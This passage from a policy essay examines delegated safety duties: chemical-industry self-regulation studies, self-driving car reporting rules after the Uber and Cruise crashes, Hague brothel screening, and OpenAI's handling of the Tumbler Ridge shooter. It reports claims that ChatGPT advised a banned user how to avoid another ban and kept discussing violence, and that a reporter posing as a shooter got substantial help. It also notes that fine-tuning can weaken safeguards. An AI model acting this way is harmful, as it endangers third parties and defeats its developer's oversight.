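The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They examined 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001, and counted 304 work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

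Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 for other firms. But firms with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed something that affected the decision to join without directly affecting accidents. They used a feature of air pollution law. The government already required firms to control certain hazardous air pollutants. If these made up much of a firm's emissions, the programme's pollution code added little to its costs, so it had more reason to join for the good publicity. The equipment that removes these pollutants from a plant's exhaust has little to do with accidents such as tank explosions or workers' falls.

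After this adjustment, they estimated that members' plants had 1.32 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, 69 percent fewer than the 4.31 expected without the programme. They estimated an 86 percent reduction in accidents that involved leaks, fires or explosions, or breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes.

These estimates are very imprecise. They are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The model also implies that, without the programme, members would have had 6.70 leaks, fires and other code-related accidents per 100 plants a year. That can't be right, because these accidents are a subset of all serious accidents, for which the estimate was only 4.31. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the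 reduction was just 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but it is hard to say how many.

A promise without penalties could plausibly have this effect. The chief executive had to sign the yearly safety report, and the heads of leading firms used regional meetings to press those who were behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety. This may have made senior managers pay attention to dangers they would otherwise have left to others.

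### Why accidents fell and emissions did not

One explanation is that members kept their promise to protect their own staff and property, but neglected their promise to protect their neighbours, because they bore the cost of accidents themselves. An accident in the industry did about $26 million of property damage on average, and the firm could also face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Emissions mostly affected people outside the plant. Several of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a firm often gained nothing by releasing less of them.

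Finger and Gamper-Rabindran favour an explanation of this kind, but they add that accidents and emissions differ in how much they cost to reduce. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention and changing how people work, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. A firm that cared equally about its workers and its neighbours might therefore have reduced accidents more than emissions.

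A fairer test would compare two harms that cost about the same to prevent. For instance, researchers could check whether members reduced a cancer-causing vapour more inside the plant, where workers breathed it, than outside. The accident study doesn't provide this comparison because it counted only deaths and hospital stays from accidents, so it missed cancers, which take years to appear. Members may have neglected slow harm to their own workers too.

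Publicity may also have played a part. Responsible Care began after an accident that made headlines around the world, and firms that wanted to protect the industry's name had good reason to prevent another. If so, they would work to prevent explosions even if most of the likely victims were strangers, as at Bhopal. Emissions are less dramatic, but they were not secret. Coglianese and Nash report that some managers were shocked when the first figures in the inventory put their companies at or near the top of the government's list of polluters.

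The cost to the firm seems the most convincing of these explanations, because it covers both what a firm would lose from an accident and what it would have to spend on emissions. Preventing an explosion protects a plant's neighbours as well as its workers, but the study counted only work-related accidents, so it didn't measure how much neighbours benefited. Neighbours were least protected when protecting them required spending that did little for anyone inside the plant.

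### States that required a plan but not its completion

Several American states tried to reduce toxic pollution by law at around the same time. In Massachusetts, the campaign for a law grew out of a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s, environmental campaigners seemed likely to win bans on a broad range of chemicals. Industry negotiated with them to avoid the bans, and in 1989 the legislature unanimously passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act.

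The Act requires firms to track toxic chemicals through their plants and write plans for using less of them. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, and firms must report on their planning to the state. Firms don't have to carry out their plans, so their commitment is formally weaker than that of Responsible Care members, who had promised to keep reducing their pollution.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied the effects of pollution-planning laws, which 14 states adopted. She compared changes in toxic releases at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under a planning law reduced the total weight of their releases by more than plants elsewhere, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

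This design avoids the main difficulty in the studies of Responsible Care, because a plant under a planning law couldn't opt out. But states chose whether to pass such a law, and a state with strong environmental campaigners might also have put pressure on polluters in other ways, which could explain some of the improvement. The total weight of releases is also a crude measure, since a plant can lower it by cutting a fairly harmless chemical that it releases in large amounts. Plants have to report a chemical only if they handle more than a certain amount, generally 25,000 pounds a year for one they make or process. A plant that drops just below the limit can stop reporting, which makes its releases appear to fall to zero. This is a good reason to check, as Bennear did, whether plants subject to the laws reported fewer chemicals.

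In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a plan that nobody has to follow can still reduce pollution if planning uncovers savings that the firm didn't expect. For example, a factory that has to track a solvent might find that it is buying far more than it needs and letting the rest evaporate. It would then cut the waste to save money, and its neighbours would breathe cleaner air. The effect could fade once firms have found the cheap savings. A law that requires only planning also gives a firm no reason to carry out an expensive measure that would help only its neighbours.

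Bennear's results suggest that a modest legal requirement, with a certified plan and a report to the state, can reduce emissions where Responsible Care's more ambitious voluntary promise did not. But she studied manufacturing in general, not just chemicals, so her results can't show that a planning law would have worked better than Responsible Care on the same plants.

### Surveillance and outside certification

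Whether firms keep a promise to police themselves also depends on regulators. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had made such a promise. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Plants that had promised without an explicit threat of penalties were also more likely to follow through. A plant that promises under threat may mainly want to remove the threat, and its compliance can end up being symbolic.

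Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promise. This raises doubts about Responsible Care, which attracted firms that polluted more than their peers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The American nuclear industry's safety programme had stronger backing than the chemical industry's. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had easier conditions than the chemical industry, because it had fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox suggest that an industry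 programme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in protecting it.

Responsible Care later moved some way in this direction. In 2002 the industry responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

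Certification makes it harder for a chief executive to sign a report about work that nobody has done. However, the certifier checks a management system, and a firm can have an excellent system but set very modest pollution targets. Certifiers may also be lenient with the firms that pay them, as factory auditors in India were in one experiment. The pollution and accident studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cover the programme only up to 2001, before it had these outside checks.

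The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Protecting the Environment* that members' plants reduced their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent between 2017 and 2023. Like the evidence of members' progress in the 1990s, this figure doesn't show whether other companies reduced their emissions by more.

In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash consider voluntary programmes and planning laws, and conclude that efforts to change how firms manage themselves can reduce pollution. But they doubt that the improvements will be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on such methods. They think success depends partly on whether firms have to carry out their plans, what information they share with outsiders, and who audits them. The American Chemistry Council and the Environmental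 Protection Agency helped fund their work.

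## Self-driving cars, from voluntary safety reports to compulsory crash reports

In 2017 American regulators asked developers of self-driving cars to voluntarily describe their own approaches to safety. Chemical companies had gone further by promising to follow a common set of practices. In 2021, after a test car had killed a pedestrian, the regulators ordered companies to report their crashes.

### The 2017 invitation

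The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for American vehicles, while the states regulate how people drive them. In a 2016 document, NHTSA proposed asking developers for a safety report and warned that it might one day make the report compulsory. A year later it replaced the document with *Automated Driving Systems*, which took what NHTSA called a "nonregulatory approach". It invited each company to publish a *voluntary safety self-assessment* covering 12 areas, including how the car detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, and how the developer tests it. The new version dropped privacy, registration and ethics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed this in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, arguing that privacy and registration were other authorities' responsibility and that nobody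 agreed on ethics.

NHTSA provided a template for the reports but didn't say what would count as a good answer, and it didn't approve or grade them. Companies that published a report mainly gained good publicity. NHTSA listed these companies on a website and praised their commitment to safety in *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*.

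Few companies published safety self-assessments at first. Waymo, Google's sister company, was the only one to have done so when the campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*. By mid-2019 there were 16 reports, while 62 developers held permits to test in California alone. The reports and permits don't cover exactly the same companies, but most companies testing at the time had clearly published nothing.

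John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog called the first three reports "slick marketing brochures" that didn't show which tests the cars had passed. Federal accident investigators later found that the reports differed widely in detail and topics. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* was more favorable, noting that the reports had generally become more informative over time. The scheme still exists, and NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page lists 26 reports. It also lists nine companies, including Uber, whose links NHTSA has removed because they no longer work.

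### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

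The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a pedestrian crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only make the crash less severe. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

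Avoiding a crash therefore depended on the employee, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, but it also cited research showing that people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had originally put two people in each car but cut this to one about five months before the crash so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year.

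Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Some of the division's policies were symbolic compliance. For example, it required drug tests before hiring, at random and after any accident, but it never tested the operator involved in the crash, even afterward.

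Uber knew that pedestrians crossed in unexpected places, and it used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. It had stopped carrying passengers the previous November, so the tests endangered only its own staff and strangers on the road. Braking for a false alarm would have jolted the operator and interrupted a test, while failing to brake for a real hazard could kill someone outside the car. This fits the idea that firms take less care to protect third parties, but Uber was careless about its staff too. Its communication with operators about fatigue consisted of one memo to their supervisors.

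Uber published its safety self-assessment on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after Herzberg died. By then it was reorganising its whole programme. When it resumed testing that December, it had a separate safety department, put two people in each car and limited speeds to 25 mph instead of 45. An earlier self-assessment might not have helped much, because NHTSA's guidance included little about training or supervising operators, where Uber failed most clearly.

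Arizona hadn't asked Uber for a safety plan either. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's oversight committee met only twice, and the state collected no safety information from developers. The fatal crash was not the first involving Uber's 40 cars in Tempe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to the news story *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced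 a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

British prosecutors would have had an easier case against Uber under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. The company would have struggled to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable, because it had removed the second operator and rarely checked its cameras.

### Investigators ask for compulsory reports

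The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and check whether each assessment contained adequate safeguards. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers didn't agree on how to evaluate such information and that a voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to make the industry safer and more open.

The first of these reasons is partly convincing. An official with no agreed test can't easily tell a safe plan from a well-written one, and companies might have learned to submit the same reassuring text every year. But this is mainly an argument against having officials approve the reports. NHTSA could have required companies to publish them, so that outsiders could at least see who was testing and what precautions they claimed to take.

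Pennsylvania's experience also suggests that officials can usefully question a plan before experts agree on a standard. After the Tempe crash, the state invited developers to apply for a testing permit. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing there did so, probably because they wanted the state approval that a permit signalled. Officials sent every application back for more documents or a clearer explanation before granting a permit. Six companies are too few to prove much, and nobody has measured whether the permits prevented crashes.

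### From safety plans to crash reports

In December 2020, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed compulsory reporting as an option. The following June, under a new administration, the agency issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which required companies to report serious crashes within 24 hours. The order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA didn't need a new law because it used its existing power to demand information about possible defects.

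The order requires companies to report facts about crashes, which are easier to check than a description of how a company thinks about safety. It also covers more technology than the 2017 guidance did. It applies to self-driving cars and to driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Europe and California have since required frontier AI developers to report serious incidents too.

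Under this wider scope, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes by December 2024, and its cars accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which drew on Reuters reporting. NHTSA had used the data in investigations involving six companies. Tesla has no self-assessment on NHTSA's list, and self-assessments would not have covered driver-assistance systems even if every company had filed a thorough one.

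NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second amendment, as Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, explain, gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes. The third, in April 2025, abolished the 24-hour deadline and removed several other requirements. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, for example. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current terms:

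| What happened | Car was driving itself | Driver-assistance system was on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
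| Less property damage | Monthly report, but only if no other vehicle was involved or the car hit something | No report |

Under these terms, companies must report some incidents involving third parties sooner than those involving customers. A company may have a month or more to report a minor crash that bruises a passenger, but it has five days if the car hits a pedestrian, however lightly. The order doesn't make the car safer by itself, but it makes it harder for a company to overlook people who have no contract with it.

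In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected that the 2025 version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that under-report. In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### What Cruise left out

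On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The human driver was responsible for the first collision, and the dragging was the clearest sign of a defect in the taxi. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it by then. It also found that employees had tried to show officials the full video in online meetings, but a poor connection had interrupted it and the employees hadn't mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude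 to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The state's motor vehicle department said it had first learned of the dragging from another government agency, while Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer supervision. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

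The federal order made it an offence to leave the dragging out of a crash report, but $2 million in federal penalties would hardly have deterred GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The state had the power to take the cars off the road, and losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, though it also cited the cost and the competition.

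GM had also published a voluntary self-assessment, but the voluntary scheme had no penalty for leaving out something important. Even under the compulsory order, NHTSA depends heavily on what companies tell it. In 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification because verification would delay the reports, and said that it already compares company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. Those comparisons may work for a crash on a busy city street, but they are less likely to expose an omission when there are few witnesses.

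### Do disclosure rules mislead people or delay safer cars?

Tesla reportedly "despises" the order and thinks the data collected under it could mislead consumers. Engadget reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order and called the data collection excessive.

Tesla is right that raw totals are a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one company's cars have 100 crashes in 100 million miles and another's have 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first company reports ten times as many crashes, but its cars crash a tenth as often per mile. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data from them, either of which would raise its total. A company that monitors its cars badly may look safer because it learns of fewer crashes.

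NHTSA accepts that the reports give early warning of defects and don't support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. But it declined to collect total mileage, which would make comparison easier, because reporting it would add to companies' work. The complaint that the data are misleading therefore seems a better argument for asking companies for more information than for abolishing the order. Waymo already publishes its mileage and uses it, along with its reported crashes, to argue that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

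Disclosure rules can also distort how companies behave. California requires developers to report how often a person or the system itself switches off the self-driving software during a test. In a 2019 paper cited by the NTSB, Koopman and Osyk warned that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control. Crash figures are harder to manipulate in this way, because few companies would accept more collisions to make a report look better.

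The order's direct burden on companies is small. NHTSA estimates that they will spend 19,208 hours a year on it, down from 31,319 under the earlier version. That is roughly 175 hours for each of about 110 companies, or about a month of one person's work. The larger worry is that publicity about crashes leads officials to hold back cars that would save lives, including pedestrians' lives. How much this matters depends on whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) finds that studies of this question differ in scope and results. Crash reports help settle it, and a company that files one can keep its cars on the road unless a regulator finds a reason to stop them.

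A more serious weakness is that the order covers only crashes, and in 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses. Yet some of the most worrying recent behaviour involved no collision. According to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses and drove through construction zones at speed. The order reveals a danger only after a car has hit something, whereas British inspectors could prosecute the Science Museum over its cooling towers before anyone fell ill.

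NHTSA can still deal with dangerous behaviour through recalls. It now also wants binding standards and tests for how self-driving cars behave, which it hopes to finish before Trump's term ends. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on safety and transparency. Truck drivers have pressed for rigorous oversight. In a letter quoted in Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), their association urged officials not to rely on "unverified assurances from industry".

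## Firms made to police their customers, from Dutch brothels to ChatGPT

Some delegated safety duties make a firm responsible for what other people do on its premises or with its product, whereas a company that tests self-driving cars has to control its own cars and staff. A firm with this wider duty has to find out what its customers intend, and perhaps act against people who pay it. The Hague gave its brothel owners such a duty. Canadian ministers have pressed OpenAI to police its users more closely since February 2026, when a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

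### How The Hague enlisted its brothel owners

The Netherlands lifted its ban on brothels in 2000 and left municipalities to license them. The Hague at first treated the owners as partners. It became more suspicious after two criminal cases, in 2008 and 2015, revealed that pimps and traffickers still controlled some sex workers in licensed premises. Owners hadn't always checked for coercion, and some had made deals with the traffickers.

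To study the city's response, van Wijk and Mascini read policy documents, followed police inspection teams for two days and analysed 13 interviews. They spoke to police officers, a city policymaker, accountants, and people who owned or managed brothels or "windows", the rooms that sex workers rent in certain streets. Eight owners or managers refused to take part or didn't reply, and they may have been less cooperative with the city too.

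Applicants for a licence had to pass a check on their finances and criminal record, and write an operating plan covering hygiene, customers' health, crime prevention, and the safety and independence of the sex workers. This was management-based regulation, but with far more inspection than the American fish processors faced. Police aimed to visit each premises at least six times a year, licences had to be renewed every year, and the city could close a business without going to court.

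From 2012 the owner also had to screen every newcomer. The owner checked the sex worker's passport and business registration, asked about previous workplaces and tried to judge whether anyone was forcing them to work. Police then held a second interview, searched their own records and gave or withheld permission to work. An owner who ignored a refusal risked having the brothel closed. Sex workers who rent windows are the owner's customers, so owners had to investigate the people the duty was meant to protect.

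Police withheld permission in 15 of 227 cases in 2015, 7 of 327 in 2016, and 1 of 138 in the first half of 2017. Refusals may have fallen because traffickers learned to avoid licensed premises, which would be a success, or because they learned to coach their victims. We can't tell which from these figures, because they don't show how many of the people refused were victims or how many victims the police missed.

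### Why the owners complied, and who paid for it

Most owners disliked the screening but did it because they feared losing their licences. "They'll destroy you," one brothel manager said, adding that a closure of three to six months would mean bankruptcy. The same manager asked why nobody made pallet factories investigate the exploitation of their migrant workers. Another said that judging coercion was a job for a psychologist and asked who would pay for it. A third supported screening in principle but expected that a woman working under duress would disappear rather than talk to the police. Some owners did believe in the procedure and kept using it after the city dropped it.

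The threat of closure also made owners more intrusive. Shortly before one of the inspections that van Wijk and Mascini observed, police had found sex workers with cocaine and other drugs in a prominent building, and its owner had to close temporarily. Another owner then began hiring sniffer dogs, and a third regularly searched sex workers' lockers with a master key. City policy said that owners should let sex workers choose their own hours, prices and clients. Yet when prices in one street fell as low as 15 euros and owners there put up stickers announcing a minimum of 30 euros, the city and the police praised them for looking after the sex workers. The owners had been facing criticism over their rents, which were 150 to 250 euros a day for a window.

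Van Wijk and Mascini conclude that sex workers lost independence overall, although protecting it was one of the city's stated aims. The 13 interviews included no sex workers, so this conclusion rests mainly on what owners and police said and what the researchers saw. It is still plausible, because a landlord who can lose the business over a tenant's conduct has good reason to watch the tenant closely.

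The largest owners gained, partly because they could hire staff to handle the paperwork. The rules required someone in charge to be on the premises throughout opening hours, and one small owner complained of being unable to leave for even two hours. The city also refused to issue more than 85 licences, which kept out new competitors. One manager said three people owned more or less everything in the street.

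The screening ended because of a complaint by Proud, a sex workers' rights organisation. In August 2017 the Dutch privacy authority ruled that the city could not use the interviews to record sensitive information about sex workers, and a court rejected the mayor's appeal in March 2018.

### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. None of the eight victims is known to have had relevant dealings with OpenAI, so they were third parties to the company.

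OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated system had flagged conversations in which she described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees reviewed them. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, some of them saw a possible real threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the company's standard for doing so, and the company's leaders decided not to contact the authorities.

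O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, why the company had not gone to the police. From what it could see in June 2025, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for contacting them.

People suing the company give a more damaging account, alleging that the safety team recommended a referral, that leaders vetoed it, and that the decision rested with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Claims Journal (2026) quotes another executive, Jason Kwon, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. If reviewers disagreed, the company may have made an honest mistake about a hard case, whereas leaders who overruled a clear recommendation would have known that their own specialists considered the danger real.

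The ban achieved little. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, although it had a system for spotting banned users who returned. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that she told ChatGPT about the ban, that it advised her on how to avoid another, and that she kept discussing violence with it until the day of the attack. The article relies on parts of her chat history and three unnamed sources. If its account is accurate, OpenAI's failure went well beyond its decision not to call the police.

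British Columbia's government asserts that a single call could have prevented the shooting. A call would probably have improved the chances of preventing it, but nobody can say by how much. Local police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it, so they would have had more reason than OpenAI to take a warning seriously. But they had also failed to prevent the attack despite knowing a good deal, and eight months is a long time for one warning to keep police alert.

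### What Canada demanded and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI had a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. According to Seek Your Sounds, the province says the company didn't mention Van Rootselaar's account at the meeting and didn't ask for a police contact until the next day. OpenAI says it contacted the police on its own initiative.

Federal ministers met the company later that month and were disappointed. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly. In her letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider referring the case to police, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult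 cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and openness about the company's reports to police.

OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. It apparently didn't go back and apply the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon soon asked for such a review, telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the police.

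The new criteria are still a voluntary obligation, though OpenAI accepted them under threat of legislation. That gives some reason for caution, because Short and Toffel found that American industrial plants were less likely to keep promises they had made under explicit threat. Most of the evidence that OpenAI has changed its conduct comes from OpenAI. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing the company's protocols, which could provide an outside check. That same month, a Mother Jones reporter posed as someone planning a mass shooting and found that ChatGPT occasionally refused but still gave a good deal of help. One reporter's test can't show how often this happens or whether anyone at OpenAI would have referred the conversation to the police.

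Canadian politicians have also asked for binding rules. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user, according to Fortune (2026). In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked federal officials to amend the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

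### The lawsuits

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Within days, families of the victims began suing OpenAI in California, and in early September another 30 people who had been at the school sued. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation. Kwon said the company would "continue to engage in good faith".

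The province and the local school district sued on 21 September. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product. They want the company to pay for a new school, among other costs. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that they also object to OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, which told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". OpenAI denies the families' allegations, and no court has yet tried any of these claims.

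The dispute so far has mostly been about where to hold the trials. The families' lawyers told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026) that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that relatives of a child killed through someone's wrongdoing usually recover nothing under British Columbia's compensation law. A company that expected to face only Canadian courts would therefore have had little financial reason to worry about this kind of harm. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In November, the province opposed moving its own case out of the US, arguing that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is there (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

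Outsiders may soon be able to check some of that evidence. On 3 December a federal judge, Jaqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had relied partly on Canadian privacy law and an American law on electronic communications, but the judge found it had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT. The logs should show what the chatbot said to Van Rootselaar, but not what OpenAI's leaders said to one another.

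Mother Jones reports that families of customers who killed themselves are also suing OpenAI, as are victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and that Florida has opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI denies any responsibility for suicide or violence by its users and says that it continually works to improve its safeguards. The families in Tumbler Ridge have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, whereas a customer's family can point to the company's dealings with the person who died.

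### Companies that build on someone else's model

OpenAI could read what Van Rootselaar wrote because she used its own chatbot. But many people reach a model through a *deployer*, a company that builds its product on another company's model. Snapchat's My AI, for instance, has run on OpenAI's technology. The developer may then have no relationship with the user and has to rely on the deployer to watch for misuse.

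In February 2024 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, found that AI developers took only minimal safety measures in their own products and required almost none of third-party deployers. Its follow-up six months later, *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), reviewed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the recommended changes.

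All six offered tools that filter what users type and what the model answers, and at least three offered them free, but deployers could usually leave them off. Only Microsoft reviewed and approved requests to weaken its abuse monitoring, and it limited such requests to seven kinds of use. Developers' terms banned harmful uses, but there was little public evidence of how they enforced the bans. Someone who saw a dangerous answer in Snapchat's My AI could report it in the app, but Snapchat didn't have to pass the report on to OpenAI. The think tank points out that a deployer breaking a developer's rules has no incentive to forward complaints about itself.

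These reviews are more than two years old and examined published policies, so they may have missed private enforcement by developers. But a developer and a deployer can still each assume that the other will act on a threat, unless their contract says who must. If someone describes an attack in a deployer's app, the developer may be able to see the text without knowing who wrote it, while the deployer may know the customer's name but have nobody trained to judge the threat.

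Deployers can also change the model itself. Many developers let them *fine-tune* it (train it further on their own examples), which can weaken the developer's safeguards. Meta has gone further and published some of its models for anyone to download. It can write rules for their use, but it can't watch a model running on someone else's computer or switch it off, whereas brothel owners in The Hague could search the lockers.

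A developer that does host its model has much the same power over deployers as The Hague had over brothels, because it can cut off a business that depends on it. It has less reason to use that power than the city, which collected no rent from the windows, because deployers pay it for every use of its model. The Center for American Progress expected developers to make most of their money this way.

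### False alarms and missed warnings

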